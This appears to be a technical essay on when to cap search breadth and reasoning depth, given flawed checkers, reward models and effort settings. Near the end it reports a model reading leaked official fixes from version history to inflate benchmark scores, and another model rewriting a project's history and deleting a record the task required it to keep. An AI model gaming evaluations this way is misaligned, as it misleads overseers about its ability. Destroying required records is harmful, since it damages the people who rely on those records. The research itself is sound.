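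The last column needs a further step. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, while returning nothing costs nothing. The system stops at the first answer that the checker accepts. Any attempt that it makes has a probability p of ending the search with a right answer and (1 − p)ε of ending it with a wrong one, so each further attempt is worth

p − (1 − p)εc

This expression doesn't depend on the number of attempts so far. If it is positive, the next attempt is worth making no matter how many have failed, and if it is negative, even the first attempt wasn't worth making. On a single task with a known success rate, an accept-or-reject checker therefore never produces a peak partway through the search. A fixed computing cost per attempt doesn't change this, since it lowers the value of every attempt by the same amount.

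Attempts break even when c equals p/((1 − p)ε). With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 on the hard task, the search does net harm if a wrong answer is more than a tenth as bad as a right one is good. With a rate of 1 in a million, a wrong answer could be almost 100 times as bad as a right one is good, and every cap would still give up value. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. If the rejected fixes were simply wrong, the break-even value of c is about 1.

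Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found in 2024 that the best number of attempts was often below ten, under a rule that counts false positives as losses. Their curves average over many tasks, and an average can have a peak even if no single task does. Take the company with 100 bugs again, 50 of which the model fixes in 30% of attempts and 50 of which it never fixes, with a test suite that passes 1% of wrong programs. If a wrong program costs as much as a right one is worth, each attempt on a fixable bug is worth 0.293, and each attempt on an impossible one loses 0.01. The company doesn't know which bug is which. After n rejected attempts, a fixable bug is still open with probability 0.693ⁿ and an impossible one with probability 0.99ⁿ. The next attempt pays only if

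0.293 × 0.693ⁿ > 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ

which holds up to n = 9. The tenth attempt is worth making and the eleventh isn't, because by then about 97% of the bugs still open are impossible ones. The best cap depends on the cost of a wrong program:

| Cost of a wrong program | Best number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 |

With a test suite that passes only one wrong program in 10,000, the best number of attempts per bug rises from 10 to 23 when the penalty for a wrong program is 1. Searching past that number also does little harm. At 200 attempts per bug, the search would submit about one wrong program across the whole set, compared with 44 under the original suite.

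The peak exists because attempts lose value on average for some bugs and gain it for others. Now suppose the model can fix each hard bug once in 10,000 attempts. If the checker's false-positive rate is 1 in 100, attempts on the hard bugs still lose value, and the cap of about ten attempts is still right. If the rate is 1 in a million, attempts on every bug are worth making, and the cap would leave nearly all the hard ones unfixed. Whether the company should impose the cap therefore depends on the checker, even if the model stays the same.

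Averages can also take other shapes. If the tests for some bugs are so loose that they pass one in five wrong programs, the company takes most of its losses on those bugs in the first few attempts, and rare successes on other bugs may make up for them later. Gui and colleagues note that the average over a mixture of easy and hard groups, each with its own peak, can change direction several times, and they recommend looking at the groups separately in that case.

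Iyengar also bounds how much the checker's mistakes can hurt a small search. An imperfect accept-or-reject checker falls short of one that never accepts a wrong answer by at most the number of attempts times the false-positive rate. At a rate of 1 in a million, a search of 10,000 attempts loses at most one percentage point this way. At 1 in 1,000, the bound is already 10 points at 100 attempts.

### Voting and second opinions

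Many tasks have no test suite or proof assistant. A common substitute is voting, where the system draws n answers and returns the most frequent one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that this vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. A single draw is right 30% of the time, a vote among 100 draws about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 less than 0.01% of the time. If the 30% and 40% are swapped, the vote among 100 is right about 89% of the time. More draws make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, so the success rate over a whole benchmark approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right.

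That share can be far below what the model can produce. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Iyengar reports that majority voting stays near 43%, while at least one sample is correct for 98% of the problems. Bay and Yearick conclude that the vote settles within a few dozen draws and that further draws mostly waste computing. A cap at that point would lower accuracy very little, and would raise it on problems with a popular wrong answer. Their conclusion concerns systems that cannot recognise a right answer. They accept that a sound checker, such as a test suite, proof assistant or answer key, would let the success rate keep rising with the number of samples.

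Another substitute is to have a language model judge each answer, perhaps several times, and accept the answer if most of the verdicts are favourable. Repeated verdicts help if the judge's mistakes are random, but they can do harm if it wrongly accepts the same answers every time. For example, a judge might accept right answers 95% of the time. It might also accept a third of the wrong answers, the plausible ones, 80% of the time and always reject the rest. If half of the candidates are right, then 78% of the answers accepted after one verdict are right. This falls to 77% with a majority of three verdicts and to 75% with a very large number. The extra verdicts make the judge accept nearly all the right answers, but also nearly all the plausible wrong ones.

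According to Iyengar, extra verdicts in a long search lower the share of accepted answers that are right exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Real language-model judges met this condition on a set of 500 MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. More judging there would have wasted money, and a developer who assumed the judges' mistakes were independent would have set far too wide a search.

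An unchanged checker can also become less reliable as the model improves. Stroebl and colleagues found on two sets of programming problems that tests accepted more of the wrong programs written by more accurate models. Iyengar found the same on three sets, two of which were extended versions of those Stroebl and colleagues used. A likely reason is that a stronger model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only in cases the tests leave out. For checkers that give a numerical score, Iyengar traces the effect to the acceptance threshold, which suggests that a developer could undo it by recalibrating the threshold for each new model. A pass/fail test suite has no such threshold, so the only remedy is to write more tests.

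## Whether the right cap can be found in advance

A cap preserves capability only if the developer can set it near the peak of the reward curve. A rough guess may be enough where the curve is flat around its peak, as in Gao's experiment. It would have been too imprecise for the six failing reward models that Gui and colleagues found in programming, which worked best with one or two candidates. The developer has to choose the cap before knowing which kind of curve the system has.

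### Why scores alone can't locate the peak

Suppose two checkers each score a thousand answers and produce identical lists of scores, but one gives its ten highest scores to right answers and the other to wrong answers. A wide search nearly always succeeds with the first checker and fails with the second. No calculation on the scores alone can tell the checkers apart, so somebody has to label the answers as right or wrong.

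For each pairing of a task and a reward model, Gui and colleagues tried to predict whether a cap would help. They graded each predictor by the chance that it ranks a case where a cap clearly helped above one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, scored 0.355, worse than guessing. Two predictors that need labels did much better. The success rate of the top four answers, compared with the average, scored 0.983, and the checker's accuracy on pairs of answers scored 0.972. A cap clearly helped in only nine of the 130 cases, so all three figures rest on few examples.

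With K labelled candidates per question, a developer can compute the success rate of best-of-n for any n up to K. The pool provides almost no evidence about larger budgets, because a narrow search rarely reaches a flaw in the far tail of the scores. Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve past the pool's size. Schaeffer's method of predicting the results of wide searches from narrow ones avoids this problem only because it counts a task as solved once any attempt is right, which assumes a faultless checker.

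Labels are therefore easiest to get where a cap is least useful. A proof assistant can label a million proofs, but a developer who has one can use it as the checker, and then there is no peak to find. For essays or advice, where there may be a peak, each label takes a person's time.

### Caps tested on held-out questions

When labels are available, the natural approach is to choose the cap on some questions and test it on others. Gui and colleagues did this for their 65 pairings, splitting the questions into two halves. If the top four answers in one half were right less often than the average answer, they chose the best cap for that half from eight values between 1 and 32. Otherwise they kept all 32 candidates. They then measured accuracy on the other half and repeated the test with the halves swapped.

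Compared with always using 32 candidates, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 pairings, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.7. On the six bad pairings, they raised it by an average of 9.2 points. Spread over all 65 pairings, those six gains come to 0.85 points, so they account for nearly all of the benefit. The 9.2 figure is slightly inflated because the researchers identified the six pairings from the full data, including the halves used for testing.

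The cap was easy to find when the flaw was large. In five of the six pairings, the held-out cap recovered everything the wide search had lost, and in the sixth it recovered 3.9 of 4.3 points. After correcting for multiple tests, the gains remained significant in four of the six. In three of those four, the best budget was a single candidate, so the procedure amounted to not using the reward model for that task.

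The researchers compared the cap with soft selection, which draws all 32 candidates but doesn't always return the top one. It picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the candidate's rank from 0 to 1. With λ = 0 the pick is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. At λ = 8, the top candidate of 32 is picked a little over a fifth of the time. With λ chosen on the same labelled half, soft selection gained 0.68 points over all pairings and 9.2 on the bad six, about the same as the cap. The cap uses less computing, since soft selection draws all 32 candidates every time.

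HedgeTune, the 2025 method by Khalaf and colleagues that finds the best n from a sample of true rewards, doesn't try several budgets but solves for the point where the reward curve is level. For best-of-n, the condition follows from differentiating the identity for V(n) in the previous section:

∫ Q(u) · (log u + 1/n) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The logarithm of the winner's rank averages −1/n, so the integral measures whether, among likely winners, a higher rank goes with a higher true reward. A positive value means that more candidates help, and a negative value means that the search has passed the peak. The method assumes that the curve has at most one turning point and that the validation questions resemble those the system will be given. Gui's soft selection used HedgeTune's ranking step but chose λ by accuracy on the labelled half, so its near tie with the cap is the closest available comparison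 between HedgeTune and the cap on these data.

### Stopping rules without labels

Instead of using labels, Yano and colleagues assume that the scores follow two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. As the system draws candidates for a problem, their rule fits the curves to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher average as the right answers. It then puts the two averages and spreads into the crossover formula for n*. The search stops once the system has drawn at least 32 candidates, the wrong-answer curve is the wider one, and n* is no larger than the number drawn.

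The test of the rule used the 10,000 answers collected for each problem, with a planned budget of 8,192. The table separates the affected problems, where more search eventually makes results worse, from the rest.

| Reward model | All problems: no stopping | All problems: with the rule | Affected problems: no stopping | Affected problems: with the rule | Candidates saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
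| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves a fifth to a third of the computing while barely reducing average accuracy, but it is much less successful at finding the peak. With the Skywork 8B model, the affected problems reached 16% at 256 candidates, so the rule regained only about a third of the later loss. One reason is that it targets the crossover, which in the earlier example with spreads of 1.3 and 1 came at 260 candidates, long after the peak at about 20.

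The assumption can also fail outright, when right answers score lower on average but vary more. The rule then treats them as wrong answers and ends a search that would have improved. Yano and colleagues found this pattern in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two averages to differ by at least 1 cut that to 0.4%, but also reduced the share of cases where the rule could usefully act from 71% to 57%.

Hard tasks pose a worse problem. If the policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the first few hundred scores probably all belong to wrong answers. The fit still returns two groups, perhaps polished wrong answers and careless ones. If the careless group has the wider spread, the rule may stop the search long before a right answer is likely to appear.

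Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, ask instead when another candidate is no longer worth generating. Their method maximises the best score so far minus a fixed penalty c for each candidate. It assumes scores follow a bell curve with an unknown average and spread, estimates both from three initial candidates, and updates the estimates after each new one. It stops when the expected gain from continuing falls to c.

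The calculation is simplest if the average and the spread σ are already known. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the best score exceeds the average. One more candidate then raises the best score by an expected

σ · (φ(z) − z·(1 − Φ(z)))

where φ is the bell curve's density and Φ the probability of a score below z. With σ = 1 and c = 0.1, the default that Wan and colleagues recommend, the search stops once the best score is about 0.9 standard deviations above the average, which takes 5.4 candidates on average. With σ = 2 it takes nine or ten.

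They compared the method with best-of-32 on three sets of competition-style mathematics problems:

| Policy | One answer | Best-of-32 | BEACON | Average candidates used by BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

BEACON reduces the number of candidates by between half and five-sixths, but lowers accuracy by about one point. It draws the candidates one after another, which slows the answer. For the Llama model, drawing them in batches of eight made the process 2.85 times as fast but raised the average number of candidates from 15.8 to 19.4.

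BEACON stops when another candidate is no longer worth the compute, so its stopping point need not match the peak in true reward. Wan and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes accurate scores, and that a badly calibrated reward model could lead to poor stopping decisions. For example, a wide spread of scores makes BEACON search longer, because the next candidate might score much higher. If wrong answers cause the spread, Yano's rule would stop instead.

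### A guarantee from reinforcement learning

Researchers had already looked for a provably safe point at which to stop training, which changes the policy itself instead of choosing among its outputs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) used small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent walks to a goal. The researchers could compute both the true reward and an imperfect proxy exactly in these worlds, so they could track the true reward as they optimized the policy harder for the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 trials.

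Their explanation is geometric. A policy's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and these frequencies define a point in a space with flat boundaries. Each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a boundary, then along the boundary in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction. True reward rises while the angle between the path and the true reward's direction is less than 90°, and falls once it is greater.

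From this, Karwowski and colleagues derived an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, and bounds on how far the result can fall short of the best. If the developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, any step less than 90° − θ from the proxy must raise true reward, and any step beyond that might lower it. Since the path only turns away from the proxy, training can stop at the first step past this limit.

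A hypothetical example shows how much reward such a guarantee can give up. Suppose training runs along three stretches of equal length, at 0°, 50° and 70° from the proxy, and the true reward is known to lie within 30° of the proxy. The limit is then 60°, so training stops before the last stretch. This avoids a loss of up to 0.17 in true reward but gives up a gain of up to 0.77, measured in units of the gain from the opening stretch. If the proxy is perfect, stopping there gives up 17% of the attainable reward. If the developer knows only that the true reward lies within 45°, training has to stop after the opening stretch, which gives up half of the attainable reward when the proxy is perfect.

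The less the developer knows about the checker's errors, the more reward they must give up for the guarantee, as with Gillen's worst-case limit on quantilizers. Estimating the angle θ also requires information about the true reward, so the rule still needs something like labels.

### One cap for easy and hard tasks

The methods so far take the tasks as given, but a company usually has a mix of tasks. Suppose half of them are easy, but their checker has the hypothetical flaw from the previous section, where the top 1% of scores go mostly to wrong answers. The success rate on these tasks peaks at five candidates. The other half are hard tasks that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, but a faultless checker recognises every solution.

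| Candidates per task | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 0.5% | 33.6% |
| 32 | 56.2% | 3.2% | 29.7% |
| 100 | 38.3% | 9.5% | 23.9% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 3,000 | 20.0% | 95.0% | 57.5% |

A company with 100 labelled candidates per task would see the average peak at five candidates and then fall. If it set the cap at five, it would solve only one hard task in 200. A company that could test 3,000 candidates for every task would solve more tasks overall, but far fewer of the easy ones. With a cap of five for the easy tasks and 3,000 for the hard ones, it would solve 80.8% of all tasks, 23 percentage points more than with the best single cap in the table.

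To get this benefit, the company has to know which kind of task it is facing, which is easy if the two kinds use different checkers. If it has to guess, and guesses wrong one time in ten, it still solves 73.8% of tasks. Separate caps beat the single cap as long as the company guesses wrong less than about a third of the time.

In real data, the sorting may have to separate even different models doing the same task. With the reward model Eurus-7B on programming tasks, searching through 32 candidates lost 1.1 points from the peak when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the programs, and 17.8 points when Claude 3 Haiku did. Gui and colleagues conclude that no single safe budget exists for the task. But finer sorting leaves fewer labels for choosing each cap. With about 500 questions, they estimated that capping Eurus-7B gained 5.9 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 9.3. Dividing the questions into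 four groups would roughly double the width of the interval in each, so a gain of that size could no longer be distinguished from chance.

Label-free rules avoid this problem because they set a separate cap for each question. Wan and colleagues report that BEACON is more accurate than best-of-n when both use the same average number of candidates, because it generates more candidates for questions with more variable scores. Yano's rule gains less from setting separate caps. With the Skywork 8B model it reached 39.4% accuracy, and interpolating between the tested budgets suggests that a fixed cap with the same total computation would have reached about 39.2%.

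### Searching on, but choosing more cautiously

Another response to the difficulty of placing a cap is to keep searching but distrust the highest scores, an approach researchers call pessimism. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how far the selected answers as a group may drift from the policy's ordinary output, and accept or reject candidates at random to stay within that limit. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, their method keeps improving as n grows but struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The strength of their limit works much like a cap, because it fixes how much selection the method may apply, however many candidates it draws.

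*From Curiosity to Caution* applies the pessimism to each answer instead. Its authors trained a small network on the policy's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts badly for answers unlike those it has seen, so they subtract its error, multiplied by a weight, from the answer's score. They trained it only on GSM8K, the school word problems, and tested it there, on 500 harder MATH problems and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics. The best result of ordinary best-of-n at any budget is what a perfectly placed cap would achieve:

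| Test set | Best-of-n at its best budget | Best-of-512 | Best-of-512 with the penalty | Best-of-512 by the penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevents much of the damage from a wide search, but it doesn't make a cap unnecessary. On GSM8K it beats the best possible cap by nearly two points, while on the other two sets a well-placed cap would have done better. The text describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising at every budget tested, but in the results table the penalized method's accuracy falls from its peak on all three sets, by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard.

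Choosing the most typical answer, without using the reward model, matched or beat the best cap in every case. This suggests the reward model was of little use on the harder sets. The paper's own examples also show the penalty favouring answers in the required format, which may account for part of its benefit.

The method requires choosing a weight instead of n. On GSM8K, accuracy depended less on the weight than on n. With 512 candidates, accuracy stayed at about 80% or more for any weight from 0.6 up to using the penalty alone, but it was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2. The researchers expect the best weight to vary with the task and the checker, so a careful developer would again need labelled answers to choose it.

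Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to avoid the need for labels by estimating how heavy the upper tail of the scores is. The heavier the tail, the more pessimistically their method selects. Gui's results give some reason to doubt this approach, because the spread of the highest scores did not predict where a cap would help. But Gui's data lacked the normalised rewards that the method requires, so the two approaches have not been compared directly.

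Pessimism also has a drawback on hard problems. An original proof is unlike the policy's ordinary answers, so a penalty on unfamiliar answers lowers its score along with those of wrong answers that fool the checker. A developer who wanted a cap as protection against rare disasters still needs one, because a more cautious score doesn't lower the factor-of-n ceiling.

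## Whether limits on depth behave like limits on breadth

Most of the peaks described so far come from breadth, where a system draws many candidates and a flawed checker picks a wrong one. Looking further ahead can also make a system do worse, but the cause may be errors in its model of the world, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. Each step of a plan relies on predictions about the steps before it, so errors accumulate. If each prediction independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 77% for a five-step plan and 36% for a twenty-step plan.

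### Planning with a model learned from little data

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that move between the states of a small simulated world and collect a reward at each step. The problem fixes a true horizon, T, which is roughly how many steps of future reward count. The agent can plan with a shorter horizon, H, but the researchers still judge it by the true one. (Formally, a horizon comes from a discount factor γ, which shrinks a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ and corresponds to 1/(1 − γ) steps.)

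The agent learns its model from n observations of every action in every state. The researchers proved an upper limit on how much reward it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. In terms of horizons, and in units of the largest reward available in one step, the limit is

loss ≤ (T − H) + 2H²ε

with high probability. The term T − H covers the rewards that the agent ignores because they lie beyond its horizon. The term 2H²ε covers mistakes in the learned model, where ε shrinks as 1/√n. H is squared because one wrong prediction can misjudge up to H steps of later reward, and such mistakes add up over H steps.

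A longer horizon reduces the first loss and increases the second. If ε is treated as fixed, the limit is lowest at H = 1/(4ε), so quadrupling the data, which halves ε, doubles the best horizon. The table shows the limit for a true horizon of 100 steps.

| Planning horizon | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.005 (4 times the data) | ε = 0.0025 (16 times the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92 | 91 | 90.5 |
| 25 | 87.5 | 81 | 78 |
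| 50 | 100 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

The formula gives the right direction, but its numbers are very pessimistic. No agent can lose more than 100 here, so an upper bound of 200 is uninformative. In a world with ten states and two actions, reaching an ε of 0.01 would take about 68,000 observations of each action in each state.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured the effect in 1,000 random worlds of that size with a true horizon of 100 steps. Each agent learned from between 5 and 50 sequences of ten random moves. On average, the best planning horizon was under three steps at every amount of data, and it lengthened as the data grew.

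Their explanation is overfitting, or mistaking noise in the data for a pattern. If the agent knows the rewards and looks only one step ahead, a single policy can be best, whatever the agent estimates the results of its actions to be. If it looks far enough ahead in a ten-state world, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best. The agent then chooses among them using noisy estimates, much as a wide search chooses among candidates using a noisy score.

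The best search depth also depends on breadth. In another test, the agent had an exact simulator, but the task was too large to plan completely, so it sampled random sequences of future moves. Whether it sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sequences, an intermediate depth earned the most reward, and that depth grew with the number of sequences. In this setting, a developer who caps breadth can cap depth more tightly without losing more reward.

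A good depth may be easier to find than a good n. Jiang and colleagues split the agent's data into three parts, planned at different horizons with two, and tested the plans on the third. Choosing the horizon this way did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon at each amount of data, although small test sets can bias the choice. The agent's experience supplies the labels for this test, whereas a developer with only a reward model has to collect labels to choose n.

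This argument for shorter planning no longer applies when the model is accurate. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, a follow-up on the same kind of simulated world (a Markov decision process, or MDP), examines that case. A shorter horizon then saves computing but cannot improve the plan, and the structure of the problem limits how much reward the shorter plan loses. For example, the loss is small if each action affects only the next few steps.

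### Deeper search in games

A chess program has an exact model of the rules, but it usually can't search to the end of the game. It scores the positions where its search stops and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that, for a large class of artificial games, searching deeper in this way made a program's choices more random unless the search reached the end of the game.

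A simple model shows how searching deeper can increase errors. Suppose every position offers two moves, and a position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose also that neighbouring positions are unrelated and that 62% of positions are won, the share that stays constant from one level to the next. The program judges a lost position correctly only if it judges both of the next positions correctly, so the error rate on lost positions is about twice that on won positions one move deeper. The error rate on won positions is about 0.76 times that on lost positions one move deeper. Errors therefore grow by about half with every two moves of depth. If the scoring is wrong for 5% of positions, the program misjudges 7% after searching two moves deep, 11% after four and 20% after eight.

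Deeper search usually helps in chess because a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions, so one wrong score rarely changes the overall evaluation. Scores also tend to become more reliable near the end of a game, and programs search further through captures before scoring a position. In the simple model, deeper search would help if each extra move cut the scoring error by more than about a fifth. A depth cap therefore usually weakens a chess program, but it would have improved play in Nau's games.

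### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which language models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, a prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability puzzles or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. In another, a model predicts students' grades from their habits, some of which have little to do with grades. A third consists of logic puzzles with many interlocking clues.

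The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the natural setup, they drew five answers per question and ranked them by length.

| Task | Model | Setup | Accuracy with short reasoning | Accuracy with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with mathematical distractors | Claude Opus 4 | Both | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
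| Counting, with code as the distractor | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| Counting, with five mathematical distractors | DeepSeek R1 | Natural | 70% | 30% |

When models predicted grades without examples, several relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress as they reasoned longer. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

Only the controlled setup tests something like a cap. In the natural setup, an answer may be long because the model has already gone wrong, and stopping the model early wouldn't make the answer right. DeepSeek R1's drop from 70% to 30% did not appear in the controlled setup. On the logic puzzles, all three models that the paper discusses in detail did worse with longer reasoning in the natural setup. In the controlled setup, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered, while the changes in the accuracy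 of OpenAI's o3 were mostly noise.

These tasks were also designed to find failures. The same models kept their accuracy with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including Cobbe's school word problems. All nine models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current systems.

### What a higher effort setting changes

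Many vendors now offer an effort setting, which adjusts how much a model reasons and, in longer tasks, how many steps it takes. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models at several settings with the same tasks and software. The table compares the lowest setting that includes reasoning with the highest setting tested. AIME is a mathematics competition, and the SWE-Bench Pro scores come from a corrected version of 44 of its tasks.

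| Model | AIME | TerminalBench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% → 97% | 49% → 71% | 48% → 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90% → 97% | 65% → 74% | 50% → 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% → 100% | 76% → 82% | 59% → 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% → 97% | 57% → 75% | 57% → 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86% → 91% | 72% → 72% | 55% → 43% |
| Inkling | 78% → 94% | 31% → 37% | 25% → 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% → 91% | 78% → 73% | 55% → 70% |
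| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% → 95% | 56% → 70% | 55% → 73% |

The net effect is usually a gain, averaging about 13 points on AIME, 9 on TerminalBench and 8 on SWE-Bench Pro. But the highest setting isn't always the best. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at its second-highest setting and 73 at the highest. With one run per task, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

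Models also regularly fail at higher effort on tasks they solved at lower effort. In that step from 76 to 73, Sol lost eight tasks and gained five. All eight models failed at their highest setting on some TerminalBench tasks that they had solved at their lowest. Much of this is probably luck. If a model solves a task 80% of the time at both settings, it will succeed at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 16% of the time.

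Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort setting. They counted a task as lost only if a model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four times at the higher one. Four of the five models lost between 2 and 11 tasks when moving from the lowest setting to the highest. The researchers found that these reversals occur about as often as expected by chance, and they don't claim that more effort makes particular tasks harder. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a user who gets a single run can't count on a higher setting to solve the tasks a lower one solved.

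Scores that stay the same as effort changes don't show that a depth cap is harmless either. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports identical scores for Claude Opus 5 at five effort settings on two software tasks, but the model already had full marks on both at the default setting, so more effort could not have raised its scores.

More depth, like more breadth, can let a model exploit a flawed checker. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the software's version history sometimes contains the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at the highest, and its score rose from 61% to 77%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, Sol scored 59% at both settings. Across the eight models, the average gain from higher effort fell from 26 points to 8, although these figures are rough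 because there were only 44 tasks.

More steps also give a system more chances to break something. In one TerminalBench task, GLM-5.2 at its highest setting rewrote a project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep. Its run at a lower setting passed.

Limiting one kind of depth may push a system towards another. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning switched off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. A cap on reasoning before each step can therefore lengthen the whole attempt unless the developer also caps the total.

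### One long attempt or ten short ones

With a fixed total budget, a cap on depth leaves more for breadth. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten independent attempts that used a tenth each, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. They averaged the scores over six models at the largest budget for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts start to win |
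|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Ten short attempts won on every benchmark at the largest budgets, but on the last three they won only near the limit. Those three require a model to work with tools over many steps, and a short attempt often ends before it can succeed. On the questions in the first two rows, even a short attempt can produce a good answer, and starting over may avoid an early mistake.

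The comparison depends on how quickly the success rate falls as attempts get shorter. Suppose one long attempt solves a task 40% of the time. Ten independent short attempts do better if each succeeds more than 5% of the time, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 40%. If each succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is just under 10%.

Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though with only twelve problems this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a depth cap will reduce capability more as models improve. This way of counting also favours breadth, because it again assumes a perfect checker. However, McFadyen and colleagues checked that automatic grading errors did not explain the large gains on HealthBench and Humanity's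 Last Exam.

The DeepSWE results show the same limit on what breadth can replace. Sun and colleagues estimated the success rate of two attempts at different effort settings, with the second made only if the first failed. The figures in brackets are the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% ($0.03) | 57% ($0.31) | 71% ($0.43) |
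| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% ($0.61) | 65% ($1.69) | 72% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% ($1.69) | 77% ($3.80) | 80% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% ($3.81) | 59% ($10.99) | 64% ($17.61) |

For the price of Luna's two high-effort attempts, a developer could buy about 29 low-effort ones. Even if each low-effort attempt had the same independent chance of success on every task, together they would solve only about a third of the tasks, compared with 71% for the two high-effort attempts. In practice they would do worse, because low-effort attempts keep failing on the same tasks. With four low-effort runs per task, Luna solved only five of the 113 tasks.

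Starting at low effort and raising it only after a failure costs 28% to 38% less than making two high-effort attempts, but scores 3 to 14 points lower. This requires a reliable check of the first answer. Sun and colleagues also asked models to pick their own effort level from the task description, and the models did not consistently do better than choosing at random.

### Which cap costs less

On long tasks that need many connected steps, such as repairing software or proving a theorem, a cap on breadth usually reduces capability less than a cap on depth. A system cut from ten attempts to one can still solve most of the same problems if that attempt is long enough. If it keeps all ten attempts but none has room to finish, it solves almost nothing. This is why Astra would have solved only one of its Erdős conjectures under a cap of $100 per attempt.

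On short questions that a model can answer in a few thousand tokens, a depth cap lowers accuracy slightly. A breadth cap may lower it a great deal, but only if somebody can pick out the right answer; with a weak checker, it may not lower accuracy at all. The case for a depth cap is clearest when an agent plans with a poorly learned model of its surroundings, where the cap can improve results even with a perfect checker.

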